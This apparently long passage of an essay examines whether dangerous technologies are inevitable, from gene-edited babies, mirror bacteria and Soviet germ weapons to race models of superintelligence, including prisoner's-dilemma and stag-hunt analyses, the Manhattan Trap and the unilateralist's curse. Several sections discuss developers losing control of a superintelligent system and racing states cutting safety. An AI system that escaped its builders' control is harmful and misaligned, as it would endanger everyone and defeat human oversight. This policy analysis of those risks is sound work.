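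This restraint may not last much longer. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, announced that they were working towards gene-edited babies. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had been considering countries where the procedure might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it is only doing research and won't go further unless it can show that editing is safe. In May, three scientific and industry bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium. Unlike cloning, gene editing might one day offer many parents something they want, and von Neumann would have predicted the search for a country that allows it.

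### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Almost all the amino acids in our proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in our DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without their immune systems recognising it. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The scientists recommended that nobody make one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

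Nobody could make a mirror cell yet, and the group thought it would take at least ten years and a great deal of money. But some scientists wanted to make one, for the same reasons people usually want to make a new kind of cell, and some of the warning's signatories had been trying. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

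In 2025 scientists discussed the danger at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Almost everybody involved agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms, but they disagreed about how much of the research leading up to them to stop. Individual mirror molecules could make good drugs because our enzymes can't easily break them down, and a laboratory at Westlake University in China has made large mirror enzymes that can copy genetic material. Those enzymes are useful in themselves, but they are also a step towards a mirror cell.

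It is too soon to call this a success, because people find it easy to renounce something ten years away. Still, it contradicts von Neumann's prediction that people would accept a prohibition only after a disaster. The scientists who understood mirror life best proposed giving it up before anyone had built it, when stopping cost them only a few grants. If they had waited until companies had products that depended on mirror cells, they would have had to persuade far more people.

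### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States showed real restraint in giving them up, because its army had a working arsenal and had tested it in the Pacific during the 1960s. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, and the army destroyed them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers saw that germ weapons could give small countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale.

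The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted its existence in 1992.

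This example supports von Neumann's view most strongly. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, the convention included no inspections, and a government that cheated could hope for a decisive advantage. Some Soviet scientists also believed the Americans were cheating. A ban that nobody can check may be worse than no ban, because one side can break it and prepare while the other relaxes.

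Even so, the case doesn't show that the weapons were inevitable everywhere. Two rivals were similarly able to make them and signed the same treaty, but only one kept it, so feasibility can't explain the difference.

### What a list of restraints can prove

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people resisted despite strong reasons to pursue them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the group's founder, Katja Grace, lists several, including cloning, gene editing, nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators effectively prohibited trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, after some children in an early trial developed rheumatic fever. That restraint was probably a mistake, but it shows that officials can hold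 back a very valuable technology for decades without anyone else rushing to build it.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of AI, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people assume. Our impression that everything gets built comes partly from looking only at technologies that exist, since those never built leave little evidence, perhaps a few memos and a cancelled budget.

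Lists of technological restraint have the opposite problem, because the people who compile them look for successes. It is often hard to tell whether people held back from a technology or found that it was too expensive or didn't work. Climate control could be an example of either. Failed attempts at restraint also tend to be forgotten. Hardly anyone now thinks of the crossbow as something that a Church council tried to forbid in 1139.

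Most of the cases of restraint are also recent. Suppose each technology on the list had a 2% chance each year of someone building it. After 30 years about 55% of them would still be unbuilt, but after 200 years fewer than 2% would be. So a long list of technologies that have gone unbuilt for 30 years is compatible with someone eventually building them all. The list does refute the claim that people always build a thing as soon as they can, which is the claim that would matter to a government deciding what to do this decade.

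A fairer test would start with everything that experts at some date thought feasible and attractive, and then follow all of it. Von Neumann's essay contains a small list of this kind. He expected that within a few decades energy might be as free as "the unmetered air", industry would transmute elements on a large scale, automation would spread rapidly, and people would control the climate. Seventy years later, only automation has arrived on anything like the scale he imagined. The others mostly failed because they were too difficult or too expensive, though public opposition slowed nuclear power. Four predictions by one man prove very little, but they are a reminder that people who call a technology inevitable are usually assuming it will be practical.

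### "Technology happens because it is possible"

Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing Oppenheimer. A few days earlier, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. If possibility were enough, OpenAI wouldn't have needed the money. Altman may have meant only that a possible technology will find investors sooner or later, but investors can refuse, so their decisions are part of the explanation.

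The American journalist Garrison Lovely answered Altman in the Guardian in July 2025, arguing that human-level AI isn't inevitable and that people have restrained technologies before, including recombinant DNA and human cloning. These precedents are sound evidence that restraint is possible, but neither technology had nearly as much commercial demand as AI, and Berg's colleagues had far less money at stake than today's investors. In another respect, AI is easier to restrain. The Soviet Union could hide anthrax in a vaccine factory, but training the largest models requires vast numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city.

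Other people argue that AI is inevitable because technological progress follows an accelerating curve. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), traces this idea to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge argued that machines would soon transform humanity, and that this was more certain than how it would happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism in which progress in any one technology eventually slows, tracing an S-shaped curve, but a new technology that improves faster takes over before it stops, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Kurzweil extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the merging of human and machine intelligence our "destiny".

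Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks that progress as a whole follows an S-curve too and will level off. He has also made a wrong forecast by fitting a curve. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of Americans, and according to Fisher and Severini it is now around 92%. They conclude that neither side can settle the argument by fitting curves to history, because each has to assume that whatever produced the past trend will continue. Since they wrote, at the start of 2025, AI has improved much faster than most sceptics expected. That is evidence that superintelligence is feasible, but it isn't evidence that nobody could prevent it.

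Trends in technology reflect what people choose to pay for. Fisher and Severini discuss *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Computer chips kept improving steadily because companies employed more and more researchers. AI models now do some of this research, which may reverse the decline in productivity, but somebody still has to pay for the computers and decide to run them.

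### Inevitability in the Senate

Politicians repeat the claim too. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead.

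William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software across the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Dally is right about algorithms that are already public, but his point doesn't apply to models that nobody has trained yet, or to the chips they would need. Those chips, which Nvidia sells, can't be transmitted like software.

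Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any police. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had called for such a pause by signing a public letter. Blumenthal may well have been right about the politics, but as a senator he was one of the hundred or so people in the best position to change them, and a lack of policing is usually a reason to introduce it.

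Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't report how often anybody expressed each assumption, so we can't tell from her study how common the belief was. She also reads inevitability into testimony that doesn't state it. Altman, for instance, told the senators that OpenAI could either release its systems gradually, giving people time to adjust, or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. Leach objects that he left out the option of not building it. That is a fair criticism, but someone can leave out an option because they don't want it, even if they think it is possible.

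She also argues that AI companies contradict themselves when they call AI unstoppable but warn that heavy regulation would stifle it. They could reply that regulation would stop AI only in the United States, while other countries carried on. That reply is consistent, but it is a claim about rivals rather than about technology, and it needs evidence of what those rivals would do.

### How a belief in inevitability can come true

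In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, argue that once a debate assumes human-level AI is inevitable, its arrival is treated as a fixed limit on all of governments' other choices rather than an outcome they could promote or avoid. Everyone then asks, they say, how to make superintelligence safe, "given that it is coming", instead of what kinds of AI people want.

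This does happen, but they are too quick to see it. As an example of pessimistic determinism, they cite an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky whose title includes the words "we need to shut it all down". Someone who demands a shutdown must think one is possible. It is also sensible to prepare for an outcome while trying to prevent it, as people do when they install both smoke alarms and fire extinguishers.

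Fisher and Severini make the stronger claim that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. For example, two companies might each be able to build a dangerous machine. Each would prefer that nobody built it, but will go ahead if it expects the other to. Both will build the machine if they expect it to be built, and neither will if they expect restraint, so either forecast would prove correct. An accurate prediction that people will build something therefore doesn't show that they had to.

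Belief that a technology will be built can also bring in the money to build it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on work by sociologists of expectations, who have found that promising a technology helps to attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise easier to keep. Computer chips are a well-known example. After Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, the industry adopted his prediction as a timetable. Companies invested to keep pace because they assumed their competitors would, and suppliers planned their machines around the same dates.

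Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman's is about a thousand words long and full of confident assertions, while Amodei's is ten times as long and much more hedged. Yet Barkett finds that both men present powerful AI as the next stage of history and their own companies as necessary to a good outcome. Futures in which other institutions lead the work, or it goes more slowly, "simply do not appear" in either essay.

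A simpler explanation is that both men needed to reassure investors and regulators. Barkett accepts this as part of the explanation, but thinks such essays also help create the authority that the companies then claim. Two essays are a small sample, and a close reading can't establish whether they changed anyone's mind, as Barkett acknowledges. None of these papers measures how much a belief in inevitability has sped up AI.

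The wartime atomic bomb is a better-documented case of a belief having this effect. Fear of a German bomb led Rotblat and others to help build an American one, though Germany never came close to having its own.

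## The argument that someone else will build it

Many people who build powerful AI give a reason like Rotblat's, that a rival would otherwise get there first. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Hinton was talking about the past. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence now needs a longer argument, which is the pressure claim in full:

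1. If we don't build it, a rival will.
2. The result will be worse if the rival builds it first.
3. Our joining the race won't speed the rival up or make the machine more dangerous.
4. So we should try to build it first.

If all three premises are true, this is a good argument. Unlike the value and duty claims, it doesn't treat our ability to build the machine as a reason to build it, and someone could accept it while wishing nobody had the ability. But it needs every premise. If nobody else would build the machine, we could stop. If it didn't matter who was first, we would have no reason to hurry. And if our joining made the race more dangerous, we might do more harm than the rival would have done without us.

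### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined Hinton's excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which later appeared in Polish (Glover, 2003). Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover points out that this reasoning would excuse almost any wrong act, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or supervise a gas chamber.

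Few people would accept the excuse from a hired killer, but it is hard to refute if, like Glover, we judge acts by their consequences. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps. "The same" here means accepting a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position accepted, there would be no more weapons than if they had all refused. Ignoring what other people will do can also be disastrous. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country disarmed may be destroyed by one that doesn't.

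Glover thinks side effects are a more promising place to look. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research, while whoever takes the job instead probably wasn't choosing work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may make colleagues think less of weapons research, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a lie for years. Side effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Similarly, one resignation from a laboratory might make the next one easier.

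Glover admits that side effects won't always decide the question. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers may do no harm by accepting the job. Hinton's case is very different, because he was one of the few researchers who kept working on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, when most of the field had given up on them. Someone else would probably have made them work eventually, but perhaps years later. An engineer who beat a hundred good applicants to a job at a frontier developer can more plausibly say that someone else would have done the work, though the company presumably chose that engineer because it expected the others to do it less well.

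Another excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with an example in which a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million would be responsible for about 8,200 expected deaths among people alive today.

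According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, Glover ends by warning against the belief that a wrong act is all right whenever it makes no difference. People would use this belief to excuse terrible behaviour, usually with bad arguments. So even if the excuse is occasionally sound, we should be suspicious when we find ourselves using it, especially if we are well paid for the work.

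### Is the rival coming, and does it matter who is first?

In American debates about superintelligence, the rival is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to build it. They don't see the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies, which benefit from the story because it is an argument against regulating them.

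But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how critics of a ban use this as evidence that China would carry on if America stopped. The plan is a company's, but a government could take it over, so the first premise is uncertain. Rendall and his colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

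The second premise, that the result will be worse if the rival is first, depends on somebody being able to control the machine. If nobody could, it would be about equally dangerous to everyone, whoever built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a government that would build it even knowing this. Suppose American leaders think that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it and threaten human survival. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%.

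That decision depends on treating foreign domination as no better than extinction. Suppose instead that extinction has a cost of 100 and domination a cost of 20, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected cost of holding back is then

0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) = 5.6,

while the expected cost of building is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The American leaders should now hold back, although China is exactly as likely to build as before. With these probabilities, building is the better choice only if domination is at least 44% as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on this when scientists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

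### How one more team changes the race

A careful developer might join a race in the hope of making it safer. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A third developer, who would have only a 5% chance of causing one, joins and is as likely to win as each of the others. If the others carry on as before, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes them rush and their risk rises to 30%, the overall risk becomes about 22%. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the others' risk stays below 27.5%.

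*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much teams would rush to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

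Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team will keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

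If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, each team chooses less safety when there are more teams or more enmity. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
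| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions than one who doesn't know how close the race is. More teams also mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can make the race safer. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

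These percentages aren't forecasts. The teams in the model can drop all their precautions and can't make agreements, and they all have the same attitude to risk, so the model doesn't include a careful newcomer. But it gives a reason to doubt the third premise, that our joining won't make the race more dangerous. This doubt applies more to someone who founds a company than to an engineer who takes a job that another engineer would have filled, because only the founder adds a team.

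Joining the race can also help a rival directly. The Manhattan Project was meant to beat Germany to the bomb, but Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies obtained key information from it.

### Two games with different answers

People who argue that someone else will build it treat the rival's decision as fixed, but the rival may be watching them and reasoning in the same way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, to study two countries that can each develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most work) either carefully or in a rush.

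Suppose that one of the two countries always builds powerful AI first, and that the winner gets 10 and the loser 2. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that rushes while the other is careful has a 75% chance. But if either country rushes, both countries' expected payoffs fall by *c* because of the risk of catastrophe. In the first table, *c* is 1. Each cell lists our expected payoff first and the rival's second.

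| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| We rush | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the rival is careful, we get 7 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the rival rushes, we get 5 by rushing and 3 by being careful. So we should rush no matter what the rival does, and so should the rival. Both then get 5, although both could have had 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful is worth little because each side gains by breaking it, even if it is sure the other will keep its promise.

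Now let *c* be 3, and leave everything else the same.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| We rush | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival rushes, we should still rush, because that gets us 3 instead of 1. But if the rival is careful, we now do better by being careful too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them may run off after a hare. Once each side trusts the other to be careful, neither has a reason to rush. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *c* passes 2.

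"They will build it anyway" is thus a reasonable prediction in the first game, but in the second it may be self-fulfilling. If every race for power were a prisoner's dilemma, Simone Weil would have been right that the powerful can't risk moderation. In a stag hunt they can, if each has enough reason to trust the others. In the second table, being careful is the better choice if we think the rival has at least a two-in-three chance of being careful. If *c* were 10, a one-in-five chance would be enough.

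*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, applies this to a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds it loses control, *W* the benefit of winning, and *D* the harm of a catastrophe. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* to us, and holding back is worth 0, so we should hold back too if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

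This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so a greater fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean we need to trust the rival more before we hold back. Suppose *q* is 20%, *W* is 1 and *D* is 9, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If the harm to us from losing to the rival is 1, we should hold back when we think there is at least a 44% chance that the rival will too. If the harm is 3, the chance has to be at least 62%.

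A reader of the essay objected that leaders may not think the harm of a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of winning. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would prevent death from old age might accept a large risk, as in Nick Bostrom's person-affecting calculations. That leader could be in a prisoner's dilemma while most of the public was in a stag hunt.

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is harder in the race for powerful AI, since the game ends once somebody builds it. The threat of punishment works best when powerful AI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful work is profitable in the meantime. Cooperation may therefore become harder as the danger gets closer.

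### When one actor is enough

In both tables, everyone agrees about how dangerous the machine is. When developers disagree, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and Rendall and colleagues mention it as a problem even among developers who are trying to act responsibly.

Suppose five developers could each take a harmful step, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Each studies the evidence honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one takes the step. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65%.

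Even if somebody will probably take the step, that is a poor reason to take it, because whoever does is likely to be the one who has misjudged it. A developer who is alone in thinking a step is safe should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it isn't.

The developers could also agree to act only if at least three of the five approve. The chance that three or more are wrong is less than 1%. Requiring all five to approve would block too many good steps. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good step, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

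These figures change if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they read the same papers and rely on the same safety tests. If their judgements are perfectly correlated, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls from 41% to 10%, because either all five are wrong or none is. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 25%. But correlation also makes voting less useful. If all five always agree, a majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single developer.

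Whatever causes the developers' errors to be correlated may also make each developer less reliable. Suppose all five stand to make a fortune from the step, and this raises each one's chance of misjudging it to 40%. Even if their errors are perfectly correlated, the chance of harm is 40%, almost as high as with five independent developers who have no such interest. A vote among the five wouldn't reduce it, so people with nothing to gain would have to take part in the decision.

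### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They grant the assumptions that make governments want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions, a state that races faces three dangers.

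The first is war. A nuclear power that expects its rival's project to leave it defenceless has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the project is finished, perhaps by sabotage or with conventional weapons. A state that didn't understand what was at stake would have no such reason, but it wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. A state might also hold off because it expected to win, but in so close a race nobody would have time to spare for safety.

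The second danger is losing control of the machine. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve so fast that nobody else could catch up, which would leave its builders very little time to learn how to control it. The third is that a democracy might win the race and become a tyranny, because whoever controlled a machine that could defeat any army could also overpower the courts and the legislature.

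Someone could escape this argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. Perhaps its benefits would spread gradually, as those of electricity did. But then coming second would be much less harmful, which would weaken the second premise of the argument for racing. An intermediate position is the hardest to answer. A government that thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a decisive advantage might race as a precaution, though it would have to count the risks of war and of losing control against doing so.

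Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The numbers are invented, and the stag hunt with *c* at 3 required six times as much trust, so we can't tell how much trust is enough just from knowing that a game is a stag hunt.

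Roussel and colleagues model when a pause would be in each state's own interest. They assume that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and that winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing to the rival is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas imply that each will keep to a pause if the other does, as long as catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is about nine times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. "Pausing" here means taking every precaution, after which one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence. The model therefore assumes that enough care can remove the danger, which may be too hopeful.

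### A democratic lead and the difficulty of checking

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because it cares about safety. In the passages that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he says that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time making its AI safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

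That fear is reasonable, and people who oppose racing still have to say what they would do about a dictatorship that races. But the plan works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety and the rival lets it finish. Rendall and his colleagues doubt both. A large lead can also make an agreement harder, because the state that is behind has less to lose by gambling. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning at equal pace, the other will keep to a pause only if catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 1.6 times.

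*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's objection that a government could break a treaty too easily. If being a few months behind might mean being behind forever, each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was cheating. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who adds that mutual deterrence wouldn't work as it does with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but those who fear superintelligence think that building one already amounts to using it. A country that discovered too late that its rival had secretly succeeded would have nothing to retaliate with.

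Verification is a serious problem, as the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons show. Katzke and Futerman reply that checking needn't be perfect, only good enough to give each side the trust that a stag hunt requires. They expect that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, visible from satellites, and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That difference is doubtful, because frontier developers train the general-purpose models they sell in the same kind of data centres. Satellite images can show the buildings but not what the computers inside are doing, and inspectors who could see that might learn military secrets.

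Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make it possible, in the long run, to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips would then become harder to enforce every year. It could still delay superintelligence, but the governments that signed it would need a plan for using the extra time.

They think joint research on safety might succeed even if a treaty fails. It would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it, and neither government would have to trust the other to stop. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest another policy that doesn't depend on a rival's promise. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons,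 instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Neither policy would prevent a reckless developer from building an uncontrollable machine, but a country with good defences would lose less by coming second and so have less reason to rush.

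## What the AI race shows

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, explained why they thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky. They wrote that its benefits were tremendous, that it cost less to build every year, that more and more groups were building it, and that it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. They combined an argument from benefits with the pressure and inevitability claims.

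On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company that says this must think it can choose not to build superintelligence, though it may still expect someone else to build it.

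The value and duty claims are harder to find. Altman came close to the value claim in 2025, when he wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human-level intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". However, the TechRepublic article that quotes him, *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, also reports his promises about how much more people would achieve with AI. In the November post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". That sounds like a duty, but they base it on new treatments, discoveries, businesses and national security, not on the mere ability to build it.

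Developers mostly justify building powerful AI by appealing to its benefits and to competition from rivals. These stated reasons can mislead, because people who have come to want a means for its own sake usually still cite the goal they first wanted it for. To check for this, it helps to ask whether the developer names a goal other than capability, what finding would make it stop, and whether its measures of success track that goal.

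### The ends they name

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the most concrete account of a purpose for building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work.

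Anthropic also aims to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. Amodei expects it to do this through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

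Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that exists to reduce a danger therefore has a reason to become very good at producing that danger. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals are drawn into both races. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company in second place can still pull others upward, though with less force. If so, Anthropic could probably keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less.

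OpenAI's stated mission since 2018 has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In the November post, Altman and Brockman state the company's core belief differently, writing that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. They call this the reason both to keep building and to set limits. It is a good sign that the goal can count against building AI as well as for it, but they don't explain how to weigh the reasons on each side when a more capable model would empower people and also be harder to control.

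Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis used to describe a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Like Simmel's money, intelligence is a means to almost anything, so people can spend a long time on the first step without noticing they have neglected the second. DeepMind hasn't entirely neglected it. Its program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had wanted to do for about fifty years.

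In November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team led by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he defines "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems aimed at particular problems, and usually specific to one domain, rather than "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He also proposes thinking hard about the purpose of technology instead of endlessly debating capabilities or timing, which is close to what Özbekhan asked of planners.

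This is the only one of the four stated ends that clearly excludes a kind of machine. However, a system that excels in one domain isn't superintelligence in the usual sense, which means outperforming people at nearly everything. Elsewhere, Suleyman describes the mission as building "the safest, most capable systems" that keep humans in control. Safety and capability can conflict. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he told a reporter that control would come first, at the expense of maximum capability.

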